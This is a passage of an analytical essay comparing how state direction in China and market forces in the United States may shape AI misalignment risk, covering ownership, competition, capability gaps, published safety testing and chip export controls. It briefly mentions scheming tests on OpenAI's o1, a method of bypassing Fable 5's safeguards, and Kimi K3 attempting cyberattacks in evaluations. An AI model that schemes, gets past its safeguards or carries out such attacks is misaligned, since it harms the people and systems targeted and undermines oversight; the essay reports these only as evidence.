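The party has organisations inside private companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions it needs to operate. A party committee has no legal right to run a private company, but it gives the party a regular presence there and a way to pass on its priorities.

Founders also have their own ties to the party-state. Cheng and Lim cite an older study of China's 100 largest private companies, in which all but five founders or controllers had a formal connection to it. Pony Ma of Tencent and Robin Li of Baidu have held positions in national political bodies. These ties can give officials influence over founders as well as give founders a chance to lobby officials.

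China's rules for AI grew out of the party's concern with information. By 2022, apps such as ByteDance's Douyin and Toutiao were choosing news and videos for hundreds of millions of people, and a personalised feed could push aside the stories that officials wanted everyone to see. The CAC responded with rules that required companies to register their recommendation algorithms and promote "positive energy". The Carnegie Endowment considers the "positive energy" requirement too vague to enforce, but says that regulators learned from registration what information was useful and what companies could technically do. The CAC later adapted the system for generative AI. Registration lets officials examine a product and demand changes, mainly to what it tells the public.

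Companies have helped write these rules. In April 2023, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected to the draft in public, while Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published that July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

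The same government had been much harsher a few years earlier. Between 2020 and 2022, it blocked the finance company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and placed state representatives on some companies' boards. The Carnegie Endowment argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The "state direction" in a comparison has therefore changed at least twice since 2017, so models that Chinese companies trained in 2021 and 2024 were developed under somewhat different economic systems.

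The six developers below differ widely in their exposure to these channels.

| Developer | Origin and control | Notable links to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public laboratory | The state is its founder |
| Zhipu | Tsinghua professors; the founder and the chairman are key controlling shareholders | Beijing state capital in its 2026 listing |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund; the founder had absolute control after the first outside round | A national fund with voting rights; China Mobile and China Telecom as investors |
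| Alibaba | Private e-commerce and cloud company | No state equity in its cloud business; a small state stake in a subsidiary; a $2.8 billion fine |
| ByteDance | Private company with news and video apps | Registration and content rules for its algorithms |
| Moonshot | Private start-up | Based in Beijing, which refunds 30 to 40 percent of computing costs |

### Competition among Chinese developers

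Chinese AI developers compete destructively, which the state would have little reason to allow if it ran them as a single programme. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed with cuts within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. Companies also hire away each other's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) uses the Chinese word *neijuan*, or involution, for this self-destructive competition, and argues that market forces are driving China's AI rise as much as state direction is.

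Lin's evidence makes it unlikely that officials in Beijing decide what each company builds or charges. But government also causes some of the competition. More than 30 provincial governments back their own preferred companies, and some invest in companies from other provinces. One of Lin's examples is Zhipu, which had raised $257 million in state-backed deals by March 2025. Public money can keep a company in a price war that it would otherwise have to leave. Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions, not Beijing's strategy, as the reason for its investments.

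Officials compete partly to advance their careers. According to American Affairs, provincial and city officials win promotion by delivering visible achievements in favoured industries while in office. An official who needs a successful AI company before the next promotion has much the same reason to hurry as a founder who needs another round of funding. Neither gains much from a year of safety testing that nobody notices. If capitalism is dangerous because competition leads developers to rush, Chinese developers face the same danger, so China can't show what AI would be like without it.

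Yu sums up the arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The government supplies power, computers and trained people, and companies compete to use them. Yu calls this "managed pluralism". The government does not seem to have settled on what the companies should try to build. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu say they aim to reach AGI by making language models larger. Other Chinese researchers expect progress to come from robots that learn in the physical world, and still others see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, valuable mostly for its uses. American Affairs finds government support for all of these approaches.

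### Washington's part in American AI

The American government also has power over its AI industry. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Nvidia needs permission to sell its best products to some customers. In August 2025, the government agreed to take a roughly 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. That is a larger share than the Chinese state holds in 11 of the 15 national champions.

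The government is also an important customer. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The designation barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had pressed a developer to loosen restrictions on its model, whereas people who hope that governments will make AI safer usually expect them to tighten restrictions.

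A few months later, the government made Anthropic withdraw a model from the market. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It invites developers to give the government early access to new models and disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But it also sets up classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a period for government review before release, according to another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to a Commerce Department centre for testing, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports.

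Ten days after the president signed that voluntary framework, Anthropic received a compulsory order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

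The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June but kept the right to reimpose them. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Also in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the resulting system as ad hoc.

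In some respects, Anthropic got less consideration than Chinese developers did in 2023. The CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules, so scholars and companies could object before the rules were final. Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. and complied the same day. The CAC intervened mostly because of what models might tell the public, and the Commerce Department because criminals or foreign states might use a model to attack computers. Neither intervention was aimed chiefly at misalignment, so a government can have a great deal of power over developers and still do little about it.

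Some leading American developers are not ordinary profit-seeking companies either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against returns to shareholders. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. These arrangements give directors some legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but the companies still need to attract investors and customers. Other large developers, such as Google and Meta, are ordinary companies, so "the market" covers several kinds of ownership in the United States too.

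### Economics and politics arrive together

Anthropic's response to the American government points to a difference between the two countries that ownership figures miss, which is whether a company can openly oppose the state. On the day it received the Commerce Department's order, the company published a statement saying that the action was not transparent, fair or grounded in technical facts. It also challenged the Pentagon's designation in court. The government may win, but it has to defend itself before judges it does not control, and newspapers can report the argument.

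Chinese companies do influence policy, as Baidu did in 2023, but mostly in private. During the crackdown, the government nearly destroyed the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars, with little sign of hesitation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A founder who saw that might follow a hint from an official even if the state owned no shares in the company. This is partly why the golden share is so powerful. Its formal rights come from company documents, but the CAC, which controls the fund that holds some of these shares, is also the company's regulator and the country's internet censor.

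Censorship kept major Western platforms out of China, which gave Chinese companies a protected home market in which to grow. It is hard to say whether that counts as political control or industrial policy.

China combines state direction with one-party rule, so its record alone can't separate the effects of the two. If censorship hid a serious accident with a Chinese model, other developers would learn less from it, and weaker courts might not make the model's developer pay. Both could happen even if the state neither owned nor financed the developer. The Norwegian state owns most of the oil company Equinor, yet Norway has a free press and independent courts. Chile under Augusto Pinochet combined censorship with free-market policies.

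Write R(economy, politics) for the misalignment risk under a given pair of systems, and ignore every other difference between China and the United States. The comparison then gives:

R(state, one-party) − R(market, democracy)
= [R(state, one-party) − R(market, one-party)] + [R(market, one-party) − R(market, democracy)]

The first bracket is the effect of state direction in a one-party country, and the second is the effect of one-party rule in a market economy. We can't observe R(market, one-party) or R(state, democracy), because no country of either type has a frontier AI industry. Some invented numbers show how much these missing values matter.

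| Risk on a scale from 0 to 100 (invented) | Democracy | One-party rule |
|---|---|---|
| Market direction | 40 | 50 |
| State direction | 35 | 55 |

In this example, state direction adds 5 points of risk under one-party rule and removes 5 in a democracy. An observer who saw only the United States, at 40, and China, at 55, might conclude that it adds 15. A democratic government that rejected public investment in AI because of the Chinese result would make itself less safe. State direction could have these opposite effects in reality if, for instance, publicly funded developers took more care only when journalists and opposition parties were watching them.

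The order of events in China fits the view that one-party rule shaped the economic system better than it fits the reverse. The party took power in 1949, before it brought most industry under state ownership, and it kept its monopoly on power when it allowed markets to return after 1978. Since one-party rule could also affect misalignment risk through the press and the courts, it looks more like a confounder than a mediator. Some people would object to separating it from state direction at all. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central economic planning tends to destroy political freedom. If that is true of AI, one-party rule is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide some of the harm that state direction does.

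### A difference of kind or of degree

The argument that Chinese and American AI development differ in kind starts from the number of roles the Chinese state combines. The Communist Party appoints the regulators, controls the largest pool of investment capital, promotes the officials who hand out subsidies and has members inside the companies. American Affairs lists several arrangements that the United States lacks, including a national system of computing vouchers, a plan for deploying AI across the economy and a mechanism that makes local governments compete to carry out national priorities. The closest American equivalent, a programme of federal grants for regional innovation, has had little effect. On this view, the state's shareholdings are a poor measure of its control, because a government that can destroy an industry can control it without owning it.

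The argument that the two systems differ in degree starts with how China's leading AI companies operate. Private founders run most of them, set their prices, hire from rivals and decide which models to train, so most seem to fit Venkatesh's definition of capitalism. The American government, meanwhile, licenses chip sales, buys AI for its armed forces and has forced a company to switch off its best models. The two countries also intervene in different areas, which a single scale from "market" to "state" can't capture. American Affairs observes that China regulates algorithms closely while helping companies build data centres, whereas the United States has been reluctant to regulate models but puts many legal obstacles in the way of power lines and construction.

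China and the United States seem to differ more in degree than in kind on the three questions that define an economic system, which are who owns developers, who allocates capital, and what developers are rewarded for. Ownership is fairly similar, apart from laboratories such as the one in Shanghai. Capital allocation differs widely, but least at companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba, which matter most for frontier models. Both countries reward developers for gaining customers and growing, and China also rewards them for serving the government's plans. The case for a difference in kind is strongest on whether a developer can defy the government and survive, and whether the public would hear about it. Those questions concern courts, parties and the press, so the sharpest contrast between the two countries is political, although people usually cite them in an argument about economics.

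If Chinese and American models turned out to be equally prone to misalignment, that would also be poor evidence that state control makes no difference, because the similarity could come from developers in both countries working under much the same commercial pressure. A drug trial would have the same problem if the treatment group took half the dose and some of the other patients got the drug elsewhere. China does not have a fully state-run AI programme, with one developer and no race for customers, so its models cannot show whether such a programme would be far safer or far more dangerous.

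## What follows from China having started behind?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. A stronger model can do more harm and gives its developer more reason to test it, so comparing Chinese and American safety records also means comparing developers behind the frontier with developers at it.

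### Measuring the gap

CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were not public, so developers were unlikely to have trained on those questions. V4 Pro did noticeably worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report left out.

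CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model completes a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the observed successes and failures, then plots each model's ability against its release date. The lag is the horizontal distance between the Chinese and American trend lines. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of success on any given task.

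New models arrive every few weeks or months, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.9 in January 2025. The closest American model below it, o1-mini, was four months old, and the closest above it, o1, was one month old, so a lag of either four months or one month is defensible. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the first figure overstates the lag and the second understates it, and prefers to fit smooth lines through both sets of models.

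Most other 2026 estimates of the gap are shorter than CAISI's. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two Chinese models on narrow hacking tasks and found them four and five months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months. The gap may be widening again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

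Release dates can also understate the gap. In the forum discussion *the gap between US and Chinese models is < 2 months*, one participant noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched a Claude model only two months older. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in internal use when it released that Claude model, whereas Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. The participant guessed that the true gap was about six months.

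The gap looks much smaller in test scores than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that 2.7 percent separated the two countries' best models in Stanford University's AI Index, and the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent in October. Such figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 90 percent on difficult science questions, against 96 percent for GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, against GPT-5.5's 78 percent.

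### Why a follower might take fewer precautions

Many of the harms that safety researchers worry about require abilities that weaker models lack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3, Moonshot's model, tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models completed 28.5. If every developer tested most heavily when its models approached dangerous abilities, Moonshot would have had less testing to do than its American rivals, regardless of who owned it.

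That reason for doing less is getting weaker. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The evaluators told K3 to attack, so this was a test of misuse, but a misaligned model could use the same skills without being told to. K3 is also open-weight, so its developer can't recall it after discovering a problem.

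A follower can also leave alignment research to the leader, which economists call free-riding. Martin Chorzempa, who studies China at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers, regard alignment and security as hard problems that American developers are dealing with, and "think they can piggyback on that work". Free-riding can be sensible for a company with little money, because published research costs almost nothing to use and a follower can skip the methods that failed.

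But alignment research is only partly transferable. A developer can copy a training method or a published test, but it must still check that its own model behaves as intended, since two models with similar abilities may have learned different behaviors. It also cannot copy what American companies keep secret. Free-riding becomes riskier as China catches up, because a developer four months behind has much less time to wait for a remedy than one 14 months behind. If a dangerous behavior appears only in the newest models, a Chinese developer might build comparable models before anyone has published a remedy.

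The third pressure is to hurry. A leader can spend an extra month on testing and still have the best model on sale, but a follower that does the same may release a model that nobody needs. DeepSeek seems to want to catch up quickly. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) describes minutes of an investor meeting at which the company estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and aimed to narrow the gap to three to six months. Outside evaluators found a much smaller gap than the company's own estimate.

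Other parts of the minutes, which leaked in July 2026, make DeepSeek look less hurried. According to *The DeepSeek Thesis* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that his researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing. ChinaTalk thinks Liang doesn't sound like someone racing against time. Of the three pressures, haste has the weakest evidence of resulting from a late start, because competition can also make leaders feel rushed, especially when a rival is only a few months behind.

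A private company in a market economy would face all three pressures if it entered the field late. These pressures could make Chinese developers look less careful even if state direction had no effect on safety.

### What the developers are trying to build

A developer that wants AI to run factories has less reason to build a self-improving system than a developer that wants to surpass human intelligence, so differences in aims could affect misalignment risk. *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a Brookings discussion of American and Chinese policy, contrasts China's effort to integrate AI with the American push for AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told Thompson that China's leaders see AI as something that helps a huge number of industries, while Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI.

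Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese plan to accept models one or two years behind America's while using them more widely in robots, drones and factories. Alexander, who makes an exception for Liang, takes this as evidence that the Chinese mostly don't believe in superintelligence, because a country that did would never be so relaxed about a two-year delay.

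The leaked minutes suggest he was right to. According to ChinaTalk, Liang called AGI DeepSeek's "main quest" at the four-hour meeting in May 2026 and said most of the company's resources would go towards it. According to The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that translated parts of the transcript, he said DeepSeek's next model should above all be useful to DeepSeek, because it would help build the version after it. Liang saw no limit to what larger language models could achieve and expected progress to become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up.

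Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after the transcript spread, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round. The suspension is consistent with a real leak, but a convincing fake might also have prompted it. Founders are also unlikely to voice their worries in a pitch to investors, so the lack of any mention of danger in the transcript is weak evidence that DeepSeek ignores it.

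Chorzempa believes DeepSeek is less unusual than most observers assume. He told Thompson that Moonshot also gives AGI as its goal, and that executives at other Chinese companies have talked to investors about getting AI to improve itself. He acknowledged that this is a minority view.

Ownership explains little of this variation. DeepSeek's ambition seems to come from its founder, who told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent" if the company has to be rescued. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, thinks people in each country imagine a future that suits what the country already has. China has factories but is short of chips, so its researchers tend to picture AGI emerging through robots. America has plenty of chips, so its researchers picture a sudden leap in software. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, suggests that Americans building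 AI are trying to create the worlds they read about in science fiction when they were young. If aims affect risk, some of the difference in risk between the countries may come from which has the factories and which has the chips, or from the science fiction that founders read.

### Comparing at equal capability

One way to allow for a late start is to compare developers when their models were equally strong, instead of on the same date. OpenAI's o1-preview and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released a week apart in September 2024, scored 136.0 and 129.4 on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has since risen by about 14 points a year, so the gap amounted to nearly six months of progress. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and safety tests, which included outside tests of whether o1-preview would scheme, that is, secretly pursue its own aims. Alibaba's technical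 report, published in December, listed harmlessness among the qualities Alibaba had trained for but reported no tests for dangerous abilities.

The difference in published testing remains when Alibaba's model is compared with an American model of equal capability. This comparison addresses the possible objection that Alibaba's model was weaker and needed less testing. The American model is GPT-4, which scored 126.0 and was released in March 2023, 18 months before Alibaba's. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, and outside researchers had already tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources.

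The same is true of safety frameworks, in which developers set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its best model was Claude 2. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. DeepSeek had published nothing comparable by January 2025, although R1 was far stronger than either company's 2023 models.

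| Model | Release | Epoch AI score | Developer's safety publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.0 | System card at release; framework nine months later |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 119.5 | Model card at release; framework two months later |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 129.4 | Technical report without tests for dangerous abilities |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.8 | System card with outside tests for scheming |
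| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | Technical paper; safety evaluation eight months later |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | Model card a month after release |

DeepSeek's original paper on R1 described training it to be harmless. The company added a safety evaluation to the version *Nature* published in September 2025. The evaluation compared R1 with other models on safety benchmarks and tested how well it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have run other tests without publishing them.

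Elon Musk's xAI, an American company that also started late, released Grok 4 without a system card, even though the model scored higher than o1 or R1. This makes it harder to attribute DeepSeek's silence to China's economic system. A late start, or a founder with other priorities, could produce the same result in either country.

Epoch AI's scores also have wide margins of error. GPT-4's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 121.5 to 134.0, so the models in each pair are only roughly equal. And models with similar general scores can still differ in the abilities that matter for safety, such as deception or hacking.

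### Should a latecomer do more?

Comparing developers at equal capability is arguably too generous to the latecomer. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, nobody had published a system card for such a powerful language model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a safety framework. Eighteen months later, Alibaba had system cards and frameworks to copy, along with better tests. On this view, a latecomer that does only as much as the leader did at the same capability is less careful than the leader was, because the same precautions now take less effort.

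Cost is a weak reason for Chinese companies not to copy safety tests. Alexander estimates that a large American company might spend $25 million on the tests proposed in recent safety bills. That is about a third of one percent of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. People Alexander consulted at AI companies thought the true cost could be ten times higher once delay and complexity were included. DeepSeek could still afford that, since it would be about 3.4% of the round.

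Latecomers have one good reason to do less safety testing. By September 2024, people had used GPT-4 for 18 months without a catastrophe, so a new model of similar strength was less likely to be unexpectedly dangerous. Alibaba did not need to repeat every test to learn whether models at that level could take over a data centre. But while experience with GPT-4 is good evidence of what a model that strong can do, it is weaker evidence that another developer's training produced an aligned model. A latecomer could reasonably skip some tests of dangerous abilities, but it should still look for misalignment in its own models.

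### Is the lag a cause or a consequence?

Comparing the two countries at equal capability adjusts for China's lag, but whether that adjustment is appropriate depends on why China is behind. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) blames the country's economic governance. It argues that the Communist Party's control of courts, banks, universities and private firms lets it mobilise enormous resources and produce an occasional success like DeepSeek, but discourages the series of innovations that an industrial revolution requires. Control over resources also holds down household incomes and therefore demand. American companies pay high wages, so they are keener to automate, and their spending supports further research.

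If Guo and Xu are right, state direction slows Chinese AI, which changes the misalignment risk. The lag is then part of state direction's effect on that risk, so the comparison should not adjust for it.

Liang blames resources instead. According to Zhang, Liang attributed all of the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power, which American chip export controls restrict. In The Low Down's translation, he also says that OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, with more money and more chips. If China is behind because of timing and foreign policy rather than state direction, a comparison that does not adjust for the lag would wrongly credit or blame the economic system for it.

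A confounder must also influence the treatment, in this case state direction, and China's lag probably did. Catching up with America was one reason the state began directing AI development. The Carnegie Endowment's account of Beijing loosening its control when it feels behind suggests that the lag continued to affect the amount of direction. The lag may therefore have started as a confounder and later become a mediator, part of how state direction has its effect. Researchers could then adjust for how far behind China was before the 2017 plan, but not for the gap in 2026. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't cover the earlier period because it begins in 2023.

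Some invented numbers show how much depends on the answer. Suppose again that American AI has a risk of 40 out of 100 and Chinese AI a risk of 30, and that the lag lowers China's risk by 12 points, because weaker models do less harm, even after allowing for haste and free-riding. At equal capability, China's risk would be 42. If the countries are otherwise alike, and *s* is the share of the lag that state direction caused, then:

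total effect of state direction = 2 − 12*s*

| Cause of the lag | Share due to state direction (*s*) | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and chips alone | 0 | +2 points |
| Both equally | 0.5 | −4 points |
| State direction alone | 1 | −10 points |

State direction raises risk in the first case and lowers it in the others, even though the observed risks are 30 and 40 in every case. The effect changes sign when state direction accounts for only a sixth of the lag. The 2 points are the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether state-directed developers are more careful with a model of given strength. A government considering state direction would want the total, which includes any safety that comes from slower progress.

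Guo and Xu's case for a mediator is plausible but incomplete. They claim that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, yet Britain's began when few of its people could vote. Their main subject is whether China can build an AI economy, which depends on customers and cloud services as well as models. They also list causes of the lag that have little to do with economic governance, including the chip embargo and the larger supply of scientific writing in English.

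Countries with market economies, such as France, can also lag behind America. Medium 3, from the leading French developer Mistral, scored 135.4 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025. DeepSeek had reached 139.9 four months earlier, though the margins of error overlap. If a French company is at least as far behind as a Chinese one, something other than the party-state must be able to hold a country back. State direction might even have shortened China's lag by paying for computers and training researchers. In that case, *s* would be negative, and state direction would look worse than it does at equal capability.

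Even if state direction did cause China's lag, it would be odd to count the lag in its favour, because one country can be behind only if another is ahead. If the United States also adopted state direction, both countries might progress more slowly, but neither could rely on the other to discover the dangers first.

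## What do chip export controls do to the comparison?

Liang blamed DeepSeek's lag on a shortage of computing power, and the United States created much of that shortage on purpose. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Chinese developers have therefore trained nearly all their chatbots under a restriction that no American developer has faced, and that restriction could explain any difference in AI safety between the two countries.

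### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, restricting chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Both speeds matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly share their results. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 240,000 of these chips before the department restricted them too, in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's calculating power but could move data in and out of memory very quickly. It was therefore good for running models but poor for training them.

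In 2025, the Trump administration reversed its chip export policy more than once. In April it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, which froze Chinese orders. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, and that the company announced in July that it would get licences. China then restricted H20 imports itself. In May 2025, the administration also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden presidency. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, that announcement gave Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries an opening to buy advanced chips for about a year. New guidance on 31 May 2026 closed that opening, relying on a licence requirement from November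 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement had stayed in force throughout.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. From January 2026, officials would judge license applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. But members of Congress were pushing that month to restrict China's use of chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the United States was sending mixed signals about its goals.

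Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one legally in a foreign data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a licence.

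### How many chips reached China anyway

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would calculate as fast. ChinaTalk added up China's supply from four sources.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
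| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, about half of China's computing power came from rented or smuggled chips that its companies could not buy openly. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was similar, with 24 percent rented and 22 percent smuggled, according to 정 (2026) in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

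The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate based on chips that had left legitimate supply chains with another based on the number of illicit sellers inside China. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, most of them from two cases, and prosecutors have yet to prove many of these allegations in court. The rest depends on how much smuggling escapes notice, and the researchers thought that investigators might have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of it. Trade records also suggest large flows. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded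 only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Rented chips are useful only if developers can train models on them. ChinaTalk doubted that they could do this at scale, because of delays in sending data over long distances. But TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. ByteDance plans to deploy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). ChinaTalk counts each B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so these chips would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s.

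The controls still left China far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk's total for China, which includes rented and smuggled chips, is about an eighth of the world's supply. Access to these chips weakened the controls' effect on Chinese developers, but more for some than for others. ByteDance could afford billions of dollars' worth of chips abroad, while a small start-up might have had to use whatever chips it could find in China.

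### A handicap that one side gave the other

Chip export controls complicate the comparison because one of the countries being compared imposed them on the other, for reasons related to the difference under study. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a geopolitical effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier models with military and civilian uses. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy to push China back while the United States builds up its own computing power. The American government would not have imposed them on a country it trusted, or on one with no prospect of catching up.

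Yet the controls are separate from state direction because they depend on where a company has its headquarters. DeepSeek, which its founder controls, faces the same restrictions as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the state founded. A Chinese developer with no state support and no party committee would face them too. The November 2026 rule covers companies from countries under an American arms embargo. The embargo on China dates from 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing, and it stayed in place through decades of market reform. The legal category therefore has more to do with China's politics than with who owns or finances its companies.

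How a comparison should treat the controls depends on whether China would have faced them if it had left AI to the market. It might not have, because American officials worry that the party-state's power over private companies could let the army use chips that a civilian company bought. If that worry was decisive, the controls are partly a consequence of state direction, and their effect on safety is part of state direction's total effect. But a large, fast-growing rival might have worried Washington under any economic system. In the 1980s, the United States fought with Japan, a democratic ally, over semiconductors, though it used trade agreements and tariffs and did not try to cut off Japan's supply. If the controls would have come anyway, their effect is part of the gap that would exist between the countries even if both left AI to the market.

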